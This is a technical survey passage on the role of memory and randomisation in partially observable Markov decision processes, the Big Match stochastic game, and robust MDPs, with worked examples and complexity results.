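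Randomisation can sometimes replace memory almost completely. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that must reach a goal from positions it cannot tell apart. Always choosing "up" succeeds with probability 2/3. Choosing "up" with a probability p just below 1 succeeds with probability 2/3 + p/3, because an occasional "down" lets the agent finish runs that it would never finish with "up" alone. An agent with memory can always succeed. But this objective ignores delay, and the agent waits longer for the "down" it needs as p gets closer to 1, so randomisation would look worse with discounting.

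### Beliefs as states

An agent that knows the model can restore the theorem for visible states by treating its own uncertainty as the state. Its belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything it has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the belief b changes to b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = p(o | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / p(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the possible present states s, and p(o | b, a) is the total probability of the observation. The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict later states and payoffs. The problem is therefore a Markov decision process with beliefs as its states, and its Bellman equation, as Cohen and Parmentier (2022) set out in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, is

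V(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ p(o | b, a) V(b′) ],

where the second sum runs over observations. With discounting and no deadline, some stationary policy on beliefs is optimal among all general policies.

In the two-state example, the agent can hold only three beliefs: even odds at the start, certainty of state 2 after A, and certainty of state 1 after B. Being certain of the state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the start is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, as before. For the machine whose wear the agent cannot see, the counting policy is equivalent to repairing once the chance the agent assigns to wear reaches 0.875.

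The number of possible beliefs grows quickly when observations carry some information. Suppose the owner inspects one product after each run, and it is defective with probability 0.2 if the machine is now good and 0.6 if it is worn. After a repair and one run, the chance of wear is 0.75 if the product is defective and 0.33 if it is sound. Each further run can double the number of possible beliefs, so there may be 1,024 after ten runs. A complete policy on beliefs needs a rule for every probability distribution over the states, and there are infinitely many.

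Belief states make the policy stationary and the past easier to record, since the agent stores one probability per state and each update takes a sum over pairs of states. But deciding what to do with a given belief is still hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that an agent most likely cannot run an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance.

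Learning also becomes more demanding, because the update formula requires the transition and observation probabilities. Singh and colleagues object that methods based on estimating the state usually assume a known number of states and can require a lot of data. Until the estimates are accurate, the agent also wastes the computation it uses to choose actions.

### The difficulty of finding a policy

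Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that finding a good enough general policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps has no limit, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether some policy beats a given value. Their result covers both long-run averages and discounted totals, but under discounting it rules out only exact answers. With γ = 0.9 and payoffs between −1 and 1, everything after the first 110 steps changes the total by less than 0.0001. Solving a long enough finite problem therefore gives as close an approximation as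 anyone wants, though it takes an enormous amount of computation.

Deterministic memoryless policies are easier to search. Littman proved in *Memoryless policies* (1994) that this search problem is only NP-complete. There are finitely many candidates, and solving a system of linear equations is enough to check each one.

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the best randomised memoryless policy is NP-hard for an agent that always gets the same observation, as in the two-state example. Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is trivial for this agent, because there are only as many deterministic policies as actions and it can evaluate each in turn.

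The proof starts from the independent-set problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains a given number of points with no links between them. This is hard even if every point has exactly three links. The agent has one state and one action for each point, and each action leads to the state for the same point. The agent receives a penalty when the point for its action is the same as the point for its current state, or is linked to it.

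As in the two-state example, the state after the first step is the previous action, so a memoryless agent incurs a cost whenever two independently drawn points are the same or linked. The lowest probability of this is 1/α, where α is the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. The agent achieves it by choosing each point in such a set with equal probability. Anyone who could find the lowest cost could therefore work out α.

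An agent that remembered its last action would not have this difficulty. It could alternate between any two unlinked points and incur no penalty after the first step. In this family of problems, the best policy without memory performs worse than the best policy with memory and is harder to find.

Vlassis and colleagues also show that the problem is SQRT-SUM-hard. SQRT-SUM asks whether the square roots of a given list of whole numbers add up to at most some whole number. Computer scientists conjecture that SQRT-SUM can be solved in polynomial time, but they have not even shown that it is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

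Square roots arise because the best probabilities can be irrational. In one construction, each hidden state has one action that ends the run, and the agent receives a penalty at every step until it takes that action. With γ = 0.8 and two equally likely states with penalties of 1 and 2 per step, the agent takes the first state's action with probability (6√2 − 7)/4 ≈ 0.371 under the best policy. No finite decimal expresses this exactly, so a proposed policy is harder to write down and check than a deterministic one. The problem is in PSPACE, so it is no harder than finding a general policy for a fixed number of steps.

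Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, describe the same difficulty geometrically. The value of a randomised memoryless policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities. If the agent varies only its rule for one observation, the degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. The formula for the unseen machine has degree two because its two states look the same. When the agent can see the state, finding the best policy is a linear program. Here the possible occupancy measures form a curved region, so a method that improves the policy in small steps can stop at one that is only locally best.

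Finding an approximately optimal policy is also hard in general. *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 1999) reports that a polynomial-time method with a guaranteed margin of error could exist for memoryless policies only if P = NP, and for general policies only if P = PSPACE. Few computer scientists expect either equality to hold.

### Losses in test problems

Littman's 1994 paper includes a maze in which the best memoryless policy is arbitrarily worse than the best general one. Cohen and Parmentier dispute the view that memoryless policies are useless, which they say many researchers hold because of this example. An example like this shows only how large the loss can be, and measured losses vary widely.

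In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (1998), Loch and Singh tested agents that learn from experience. Standard learning methods can fail when the agent cannot see the state, because they estimate an observation's value from the value of the next observation. Singh and colleagues describe two observations that lead to the same third one. The first always brings a payoff of 2 one step later and the second does not, yet the simplest method gives both the same value. Loch and Singh used a method called Sarsa(λ), which also adjusts its estimates for choices made several steps earlier.

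In a grid world where the agent sees only the eight neighbouring squares, the best memoryless policy took 416 steps in total to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares. An agent that knew its position would have taken 404.

In a smaller maze, by contrast, the best memoryless policy earned a reward of 0.024 per step, while a policy with memory earned 0.111. One square next to a penalty looked the same as two others, so the agent without memory made the move that was safe there in all three and kept bumping into a wall. Remembering one previous observation raised its reward to 0.112 per step. The agent learned this policy in under a minute of computing time, while the method that produced the 0.111 policy took 12 hours.

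In a third task, an office with 89 states, the memoryless policy reached the goal in 77% of trials. The best belief-based policy from earlier work reached it in 59%, though it typically took fewer steps. The earlier belief-based policies only roughly approximated the optimal one, so this result does not contradict the optimality of belief policies.

Cohen and Parmentier made the broadest comparison. They computed the best memoryless policies for 28 standard test problems, each with a horizon of 20 steps, and compared the policies' values with an upper bound on the value of any policy, with or without memory. The gap was below 20% in 20 of the 28 problems, although they report the share as 60% in their summary. Half the problems had gaps of about 8% or less, and three had none. The largest gaps were 64%, 65%, 81% and 122%.

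The true losses may be smaller than these figures, because the upper bound can exceed the best achievable value. But the policies could use a different rule at each step, so they would earn the full 9 in the two-state example. The comparison therefore leaves out whatever a strictly stationary policy would lose by ignoring the step number.

The percentage gap also depends on where the payoff scale places zero. In the two-state example, the coin toss falls short of the best general policy by 100%. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the agent's choices unchanged but raises the two values to 10 and 19, which reduces the gap to 47%.

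The 122% gap comes from a problem called "tiger", where the memoryless policy has a negative value. In the standard version, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen for a reward of −1, and each sound indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. After one sound, opening a door gives 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so an agent that uses only the latest sound does best to keep listening. Memory helps because it lets the agent combine several weak pieces of evidence. After two sounds that agree, the door they indicate is safe with probability 0.97, and opening it gives about 6.7 on average.

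Cohen and Parmentier also use memoryless policies to help an agent plan. The agent tracks its belief but chooses each action as if its later decisions would be memoryless. On most of the test problems, this method did at least as well as SARSOP, a leading solver for belief policies, and each decision took 0.6 seconds or less on average.

Finding memoryless policies has since become much faster. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, adapt policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves its rules. When the agent can see the state, policy iteration can improve the rules for all steps at once. The two-state example shows why this fails when the state is hidden. An agent that always plays A is in state 2 at every step after the first, and B is better in state 2. Changing the rules for all steps at once therefore gives "always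 B", which is equally bad, and the next round changes it back to "always A".

Their method changes the rule for one step at a time and then updates either the probabilities of later states or the values of earlier choices. Starting from "always A", it first switches the opening action to B. This puts the agent in state 1 at the second step, where A is correct, and one pass through the steps produces an alternating policy. No change lowers the expected total, and the method stops when no change at a single step would raise it. This guarantees only a local optimum.

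On a random problem with 20 states and about 16.8 million deterministic policies, the method found the best policy after 11 changes. With 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, it took 0.7 seconds. A method that adjusts probabilities gradually took 516 seconds to reach the same value. A problem with 500 states took 15 seconds. These experiments compare ways of finding a memoryless policy, so they do not measure how much using memory would have improved the results.

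An agent that does use memory may benefit from having more memory than its final policy needs. Lusena and colleagues fixed the number of memory states in advance, then searched for good policies on ten test problems using trial-and-error methods such as local search, which repeatedly makes small improvements to a policy. With more memory states than an optimal policy required, the searches took longer but were more likely to find one.

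## The Big Match: two opponents and a long horizon

An agent that sees the state does not have to infer it from the past, but it may still need memory if it faces an opponent and cares about its long-run average payoff. In the Big Match, an agent without memory cannot guarantee itself more than zero, while one that counts the opponent's moves can guarantee almost half the highest possible payoff.

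The Big Match is a two-player zero-sum stochastic game, so whatever the first player gains, the opponent loses. At each step, both players see the state and the full history, then choose actions simultaneously. With discounting, neither player in such a game needs memory.

### Shapley's theorem

Shapley introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953) and proved the result for discounted games by reducing the game to a one-shot game at each state. Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game.

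In a one-shot matrix game, the first player picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the first player's payoff. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that every such game has a value. The first player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least this value by choosing rows at random with the right probabilities, and the opponent can keep it from going any higher by choosing columns in the same way.

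Now let f(s) be a guess at what a stochastic game is worth to the first player from state s. For each pair of actions a and b, add the payoff now to the expected worth of the next state, and enter the result in a matrix. The Shapley operator Φ replaces the guess with the values of these matrix games:

(Φf)(s) = val [ (1 − γ) r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) f(s′) ].

The factor 1 − γ puts discounted totals on the same scale as payoffs per step, so that earning 1 at every step is worth 1. If the opponent has only one action, the matrix has a single column and its value is its largest entry, which gives the Bellman equation.

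Applying the operator brings any two guesses closer together. If the entries of two matrices differ by at most d, their values also differ by at most d, because the best row probabilities for one matrix guarantee at least that matrix's value minus d in the other. Two guesses that differ by at most d produce matrices whose entries differ by at most γd, since γ multiplies the guesses. The operator is therefore a contraction and, as with the Bellman equation, exactly one function w satisfies Φw = w. Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* that Shapley's original game had no discount factor but could end after any step, and the smallest probability of ending took the place of 1 − γ.

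The two-state game from the first section is an easy case because the actions do not affect the next state. Matching pennies has value 0 and the other matrix has value 1. The discounted totals satisfy V(0) = 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(0), which gives the 4.74 that the first player could guarantee from state 0.

It remains to show that w is what the whole game is worth, even when both players may use general policies. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, gives a short proof. Suppose that in every state the first player uses its best row probabilities for the matrix game built from w. Then after any history, and whatever the opponent does next,

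expected value of (1 − γ) × payoff + γ × w(next state) ≥ w(present state).

If we multiply the inequality for step t by γᵗ⁻¹ and add up all the steps, every term in w cancels except the first, so the first player's discounted payoff is at least w at the starting state. By the same argument, the opponent can hold the first player to that amount. Both players therefore have optimal stationary policies, and neither could guarantee a better payoff by using the history.

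Unlike the owner of the machine, the players may have to randomise. In matching pennies, a player whose action is predictable loses. Renault (2019) points out in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that a single agent does not need to randomise because each of its matrix games has only one column.

Sorin's version of the theorem also covers players who solve the matrix games only approximately. An error of ε in each game adds up to a loss of at most ε/(1 − γ) overall. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

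### The rules, and the solution with discounting

Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957. At each step the opponent chooses 0 or 1, and the first player tries to predict the choice, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Predicting 0 has no further consequences. But the first time the first player predicts 1, the contest is over, and the payoff from that step repeats forever. The two predictions therefore amount to "continue" and "stop":

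| | Opponent plays 0 | Opponent plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First player continues | 1 now, and the game goes on | 0 now, and the game goes on |
| First player stops | 0 now and at every later step | 1 now and at every later step |

The opponent can keep the first player's payoffs low by playing 1, but the first player earns 1 forever if it stops in a round when the opponent plays 1.

Let v be the value while the game is still running, and let q be the probability that the first player stops. Its expected payoff is

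(1 − q)(1 − γ + γv) if the opponent plays 0, and (1 − q)γv + q if the opponent plays 1.

The first expression falls as q rises and the second increases, so the first player guarantees most where they are equal. This gives (1 − q)(1 − γ) = q, or

q = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

Substituting q back into either expression gives v = 1/2. Thuijsman reports the same solution in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games* and adds that the opponent's only optimal stationary policy is to toss a fair coin at every step. The first player then averages 1/2 against this policy whether it continues or stops.

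At γ = 0.99, the first player stops with probability 1/101, or about 0.0099, at each step. An opponent who always plays 0 loses 1 per step until the game stops, which takes 101 steps on average, and nothing afterwards. An opponent who always plays 1 loses nothing until the game stops and 1 per step from then on. After discounting, each loses exactly 1/2 on average.

### Why a player without memory secures nothing

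Without discounting, the same policy does badly. If the opponent always plays 0, the first player averages 0.63 over the first 100 steps, 0.10 over the first 1,000 and 0.01 over the first 10,000. The game is certain to stop eventually, and the first player gets 0 at every step after that, so the average falls toward 0.

The same happens with any other positive probability of stopping. If the first player never stops, the opponent can play 1 at every step, and the first player again earns nothing. So no stationary policy guarantees the first player a long-run average above 0. The opponent can still hold the first player to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin.

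In the Big Match, the optimal stopping probability keeps changing as the discount factor γ approaches 1. It tends to zero, and the limiting policy, never stopping, is worthless. This cannot happen in a finite problem with one agent. As Renault recounts, David Blackwell showed in 1962 that some deterministic stationary policy in such a problem stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

If the first player knows when the game will end, a clock is enough to secure an average of 1/2 over the whole game. According to Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, the player should stop with probability 1/(k + 1) when k steps remain, counting the present one. This probability is 1/2 at the last step and 1/3 at the one before.

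The long-run average models a player who knows that the game is long but not how long. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002), in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*, show that this player gains nothing from a time-dependent policy, which chooses actions based only on the step number. Under any such policy, the chance that the game stops after step N does not depend on the opponent, because only the first player can stop the game and the policy ignores what the opponent does. That chance shrinks to zero as N grows. For any ε > 0, the opponent can therefore pick an N for which it is at most ε, play 0 up to step N, and play 1 from then on. If the game stops by step N, the first player earns 0 forever. If it never stops, the first player earns 0 at every step after N. The first player earns 1 forever only if the game stops after step N, so its expected long-run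 average is at most ε.

For example, suppose that the first player stops at step t with probability 1/(t + 1)². The game is still running after 49 steps with probability 0.51, and it stops later with probability only 0.01. An opponent who switches from 0 to 1 after step 49 holds the first player to 0.01. (An opponent who had to use a stationary policy could not make this switch.)

In other games, a clock does help under the long-run average. In one of Flesch and colleagues' examples, the first player's safe action earns 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 if the opponent plays right. The other action earns 0 against left, but against right it ends the game with a payoff of 1 forever. Taking this second action with a small fixed probability ε guarantees 1 − ε, and no stationary policy guarantees 1. Taking it with probability 1/t at step t guarantees 1. If the opponent plays right often enough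 to lower the long-run average, the game is certain to end, and if the opponent hardly ever plays right, the first player earns 1 at almost every step. In another example, with two linked states, stationary policies guarantee only 0, while time-dependent ones can guarantee a payoff as close to 1 as the first player likes.

Flesch and colleagues also show that if a player has an exactly optimal policy of any kind, it has a time-dependent policy that is exactly optimal and stationary policies that come arbitrarily close to optimal. In the Big Match, the first player's stationary policies do not come close to securing 1/2, so the first player has no exactly optimal policy and can at best secure nearly 1/2.

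### Counting the opponent's moves

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found such a policy in 1968, 11 years after Gillette introduced the game. The first player keeps a running count m of how many more times the opponent has played 0 than 1. It also fixes a whole number M at the start. While the game is running, it stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

With M = 9, the chance of stopping is 1% at the first step. It rises if the opponent has played 1 more often than 0, and becomes tiny if the opponent has played 0 much more often, since the first player has then earned well by continuing. Nine 1s in a row bring the count to −9, and the first player then stops for certain, so the count never falls below −M while the game is running.

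The clock policy stops with probability 1/(t + 1)² at step t. With M = 1, the Blackwell–Ferguson policy has the same probabilities as long as the opponent plays only 0. If the opponent switches to 1 after step 49, the clock policy's chance of stopping continues to fall. Under the Blackwell–Ferguson policy, the count goes down, so the chance of stopping rises until it reaches 1 at step 100. The game is still running after step 49 with probability 0.51, and in that case the Blackwell–Ferguson policy is certain to stop while the opponent is playing 1. The first player's long-run average is therefore 0.51, compared with 0.01 under the clock policy.

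Renault proves that over any number of steps T, and against any opponent, the policy guarantees an average of at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

While the game is running, the opponent has seen the first player only continue. The opponent therefore has nothing to react to, so it is enough to consider opponents who follow a sequence of 0s and 1s fixed in advance.

Before the game stops, the count is never below −M, so the number of steps in which the opponent has played 0 is at least half the number of steps so far, minus M/2. Treating every step before the stop as worth 1/2 therefore overstates the first player's total by at most M/2, which gives the last term of the formula.

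The rest of the proof deals with how the game stops. Score the situation at 1/2 if the game is still running, 1 if it stopped well and 0 if it stopped badly. The claim is that the expected score is always at least g(M) = M/(2(M + 1)). At the first step, the game stops with probability 1/(M + 1)². If it does not, the first player is in the same position as someone starting afresh with M + 1 in place of M if the opponent played 0, or with M − 1 if it played 1. The expected score is then at least

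(1 − 1/(M + 1)²) × g(M + 1) if the opponent plays 0, and

1/(M + 1)² + (1 − 1/(M + 1)²) × g(M − 1) if it plays 1.

Both expressions equal g(M). If the opponent plays 0, a bad stop becomes possible, but the first player can guarantee more afterwards. Playing 1 does the opposite. The squared formula makes the two effects cancel, so neither action lowers the guarantee. By induction, this holds for any number of steps.

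A larger M brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2, but the benefit takes more steps to appear. With M = 49, the first player secures at least 0.488 over 10,000 steps but only 0.245 over 100.

The first player does well only because it is prepared to continue its policy from a poor count, which goes against the principle of sunk cost. Under that principle, past payoffs are gone, so a player should ignore them and choose the best policy for the future. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman observe that this seems to imply that a time-dependent policy must be good enough, which would make every policy in the Big Match worthless. With M = 9, after nine 1s in a row, the policy tells the first player to stop for certain, and an opponent who plays 0 at that moment leaves the first player with nothing. Restarting the policy from a count of zero would secure 0.45. But a player who restarted at every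 step would always be at a count of zero and would stop with probability 1% each time, which is a stationary policy that guarantees 0.

### Every finite zero-sum game

The Big Match is an absorbing game, meaning that the players can leave only one of the states. Elon Kohlberg extended Blackwell and Ferguson's result to all absorbing games in 1974. In *Stochastic games have a value*, Mertens and Neyman (1982) announced the general theorem that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value under the long-run average, and that for any margin ε, each player has a policy that secures the value to within ε. The same policy works in the infinite game and in every finite game longer than some number of steps N, which does not depend on what the opponent does. Monash independently found a weaker result in which N could vary with the opponent's policy.

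The new policy uses the optimal stationary policies from Shapley's theorem. At each step, the player acts as if it discounted the future, following the optimal stationary policy for some discount factor, but it keeps adjusting that factor. In Renault's account, the player keeps a score. After each step, it adds the payoff it has just received, subtracts the discounted value of the state it has reached, and adds a small constant. If the result is below the starting score, the player resets the score to its starting value. The higher the score, the closer to 1 the discount factor for the next step, so the player is more patient after doing well than after doing badly.

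In the Big Match, the value while the game is running is 1/2 for every discount factor. The score therefore rises by about 1/2 when the opponent plays 0 and falls by about 1/2 when it plays 1, so it behaves much like half the Blackwell–Ferguson count. The Blackwell–Ferguson policy also amounts to playing with a changing discount factor. For example, stopping with probability 1% is optimal at γ ≈ 0.9899, and with probability 0.01% at γ ≈ 0.9999.

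The method works in general only if the value of the game does not change too fast as the discount factor γ changes. Truman Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that for γ near 1 the value is a power series in some fractional power of 1 − γ. Renault gives an example where the value is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is 0.909 at γ = 0.99 and 0.990 at γ = 0.9999. With a single agent, the value is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so square roots like this do not arise.

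The proof tracks the discounted value of the current state, minus a small correction that depends on the current discount factor. The expectation of this corrected value never falls, so the opponent cannot gradually steer the game into worse states. Payoffs keep up with these values because the score drops whenever they fall behind, and it cannot drop below its starting level. The expected number of times the player must reset the score to that level has a bound that does not depend on the length of the game, so the resets have little effect in a long game.

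Thuijsman lists several classes of games in which both players have optimal stationary policies under the long-run average. These include games where only one player has a choice in each state, and games where the same player's actions always determine the chances of the next state. The Big Match is not quite in the second class, because the first player alone decides when the game stops, but the opponent's action helps determine the payoff it stops with.

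### How much memory is enough

The Blackwell–Ferguson count can reach n − 1 by step n, so the number of memory states grows in proportion to the length of the game. Whether a player can use fewer states depends on how the player's memory is updated and who can see it.

With deterministic updating, the current memory state and the latest actions determine the next memory state. An opponent who knows the policy can then work out the memory state by following the game, so the memory is public. With randomised updating, the next state also depends on chance, and the player can keep the result private or reveal it. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, note that the difference between private and public memory matters for a policy that runs on a computer. Each backup of a private memory gives an opponent another place to steal it from, whereas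 a guarantee that holds with public memory still holds against an opponent who can read the memory but not change it.

In the Big Match, a strategy that updates its memory deterministically and without a clock needs at least about n memory states over n steps to guarantee anything. No fixed, finite number of states is enough, so the number must grow without limit. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016) note in *The Big Match in Small Space* that it must then grow by at least one per step. If one step makes no new memory state reachable, no later step can either.

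Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman proved in 2025 that randomised updating reduces the number of memory states to the order of log n in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, even when the memory is public and the policy uses no clock. They start from a score like Mertens and Neyman's but allow it only certain values, each larger than the last by a factor of 1 + ε/9. With ε = 0.09, the factor is 1.01. If the score is 10,000 and the exact method would add 0.5, the new policy moves the score to 10,100 with probability 0.005 and otherwise leaves it alone, so it rises by 0.5 on average. Since the score rarely moves and its possible values are far apart, it passes through few of them.

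Once the game is long enough for the bound to apply, the number of memory states stays below about (4/ln 1.01) × ln n with probability at least 1 − 1/n². For a million steps, this is about 5,550 states, which take 13 bits to store. The Blackwell–Ferguson count takes about 20 bits, so in practice this saves little memory at this length.

No fixed number of public memory states is enough in the Big Match, even with randomised updating and a clock. The proof extends the argument about time-dependent policies, which have only one memory state. In that argument, the opponent switches from 0 to 1 once little chance of stopping remains. With more memory states, the opponent can make the switch separately for each one.

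The opponent starts by always playing 0. If the first player still expects to earn at least δ at some late steps, then at each of those steps the game must still be running in some memory state where the opponent plays 0, with a probability that is not too small. The total chance of stopping in these situations must be small from some step on, since otherwise the game would probably have stopped already. The opponent can therefore switch to 1 in these situations from that step on with little risk. This gives it a second policy, which it can change in the same way to get a third.

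At any late step, each policy on this list that still lets the first player earn δ leads to a switch in at least one more memory state. With K memory states, at most K + 1 of the policies can let the first player earn δ at that step. An opponent who picks at random from a long enough list will almost certainly pick a policy that prevents this, so the first player's long-run average is close to zero.

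The result changes completely when the memory is private. The 2016 paper by Hansen and colleagues showed that private, randomised memory needs at most some fixed power of log n states in any absorbing game. The first player looks at a random sample of the opponent's actions and takes risks only at the sampled steps. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman later settled a long-standing question by proving that a clock and two private memory states are enough to secure nearly 1/2 in the Big Match. They divide the game into longer and longer blocks, and in each block the first player tests whether the opponent is playing 1 too often. If the opponent plays 1 in too large a share of the steps, the game eventually stops, with good odds for the first player.

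| Memory states over n steps | Clock | Updating | Visible to the opponent | Best guarantee in the Big Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | With or without | None | Yes | 0 |
| Any fixed number | Without | Either kind | Yes or no | 0 |
| Any fixed number | With | Either kind | Yes | 0 |
| Two | With | Randomised | No | Nearly 1/2 |
| About log n | Without | Randomised | Yes | Nearly 1/2 |
| About n | Without | Deterministic | Yes | Nearly 1/2 |

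These figures leave out the memory a clock uses. Counting a million steps takes 20 bits, so a clock and one private bit take 21, slightly more than the original Blackwell–Ferguson count. The two-state policy saves memory only if the player has a clock anyway. The 2016 policies that use less memory also use smaller probabilities, so a computer with only a fair coin may need extra memory to produce very rare events.

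The amount of memory a player needs also depends on how "long-run average" is defined. The average payoff may not converge, so a player can be scored by the highest level its average eventually stays above or by the highest level it keeps returning to. Under the second, more lenient measure, the 2016 paper shows that the number of private memory states can grow as slowly as the player likes, provided that it does grow. A player with so little memory can miss long stretches of low payoffs if stretches of high payoffs accompany them, but this does not lower its score under the lenient measure.

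Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman left two main questions open in 2025. The first is whether the number of public memory states must grow as fast as log n. The second is whether a clock and a fixed number of private memory states, which are enough in every absorbing game, are also enough in every finite zero-sum stochastic game.

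## Unknown transition probabilities: planning against a fixed worst case

The factory owner in the machine problem knew that a good machine has a 0.5 chance of wearing out. A real owner would have to estimate this figure from maintenance records, and the best policy for the estimate may do badly if the estimate is wrong. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner has a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, instead of a single estimate. The planner looks for the policy with the highest payoff under the worst member of the set:

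max over π of [ min over P of R(π, P) ],

where π is a policy, P is a member of the uncertainty set, and R is the expected discounted total or the long-run average payoff.

The worst-case transition probabilities can depend on the policy, but they stay the same at every step. The planner can learn about them from experience, whereas the opponent in the Big Match could watch the first player and adapt.

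*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two possible worlds. A process alternates between a starting point and one of two places, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. In one world, action 1 leads to the good place and action 2 to the bad place, and in the other world the actions are reversed. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin at every visit to the starting point and earns 2.37. A time-dependent policy does no better, because its totals in the two worlds always add up to 4.74, so the smaller is at most 2.37. A general policy can toss a coin on the first visit, then keep repeating that action if it led to the good place or switch to the other if it didn't. This earns 4.29 in both worlds.

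The advantage disappears if the planner must also allow for worlds in between, where action 1 leads to the good place with some probability p and action 2 does so with probability 1 − p. If p = 0.5, both actions lead there half the time, so there is nothing to learn, and every policy earns 2.37. The larger set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

### Three kinds of uncertainty set

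Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a shop that orders stock every day without knowing the distribution of demand. If the uncertainty is independent for each state and action ("sa-rectangular"), the worst case can use a different demand distribution for each combination of current stock and order size. Demand could then be low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. If the uncertainty is independent for each state only ("s-rectangular"), demand can depend on the current stock but not on the order. If demand has the same unknown distribution every day, whatever the stock, the uncertainty is linked across states.

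The state-and-action version is the easiest to plan for, but it can make the shop guard against impossible cases, since customers do not usually buy less because the shop has ordered more.

When rewards are discounted, the set of possible transition probabilities is convex, and the probabilities in each state can be chosen independently, the planner faces a zero-sum stochastic game against an opponent who picks the transition probabilities. By Shapley's theorem, both sides have optimal stationary policies. A stationary policy for the opponent is a fixed choice of probabilities, so a fixed worst case is enough to keep the planner from getting more than the value of the game. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) conclude in *Beyond discounted returns* that an opponent who can react is no more harmful than one who cannot. Convexity matters because the opponent's best policy may be a mixture,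 which has to belong to the set.

The planner may also have to randomise when the uncertainty is independent across states but not across the actions within a state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best stationary policy takes an action with the irrational probability √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732. If the uncertainty is independent for each state and action, a deterministic stationary policy is enough.

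Wang and colleagues work through 36 combinations of assumptions about the uncertainty set, whether the planner can randomise, and how much of the past the planner and the adversary can use. The Bellman equation for robust problems fails only in some cases where the planner can use more of the past than the adversary. Wang and colleagues trace these failures to the planner's ability to learn what the adversary has chosen, as in the example with two worlds.

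### Long-run averages

Grand-Clément and colleagues found that the two kinds of unlinked set behave very differently under the long-run average:

| Uncertainty | Discounted total | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| None | A deterministic stationary policy is optimal | A deterministic stationary policy is optimal |
| Independent for each state and action | A deterministic stationary policy is optimal | A deterministic stationary policy is optimal |
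| Independent for each state only, convex | A stationary policy is optimal but may have to randomise | There may be no optimal policy, and stationary policies may do much worse than others |

Even in the second row, a worst member may not exist. In one of their examples, the planner has no choices, and the process leaves its starting state with probability α at each step. It then gets stuck in a state that pays either −1 or 0, and the chance of moving to the −1 state is at most α(1 − α) per step. If α is positive, the lowest average is −(1 − α), which approaches −1 as α shrinks. But if α is exactly 0, the process never leaves and the average is 0. The planner can still compare policies by the level their payoffs approach.

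The counterexample for the third row is the Big Match with a fixed opponent. Each time the planner continues, it earns 1 with an unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. If it stops, it gets 0 forever with probability p and 1 forever with probability 1 − p. The uncertainty set contains every p from 0 to 1, and the same p applies to both actions.

A stationary policy guarantees nothing here either, because the opponents who defeat it in the original game always play 0 or always play 1, and so are already fixed.

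A time-dependent policy solves the problem by tossing one coin at the first step. It stops then with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues forever, so its long-run average is (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 for every p. No policy guarantees more, because every policy averages 1/2 when p = 1/2. The opponent in the original game could defeat this policy by playing 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step.

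In another of their examples, one of the planner's two actions always ends the process. Taking it with a small probability ε at each step guarantees an average of at least 1 − ε, while never taking it guarantees only 0. No policy, even a history-dependent one, guarantees exactly 1. This example therefore has near-optimal stationary policies, unlike the Big Match.

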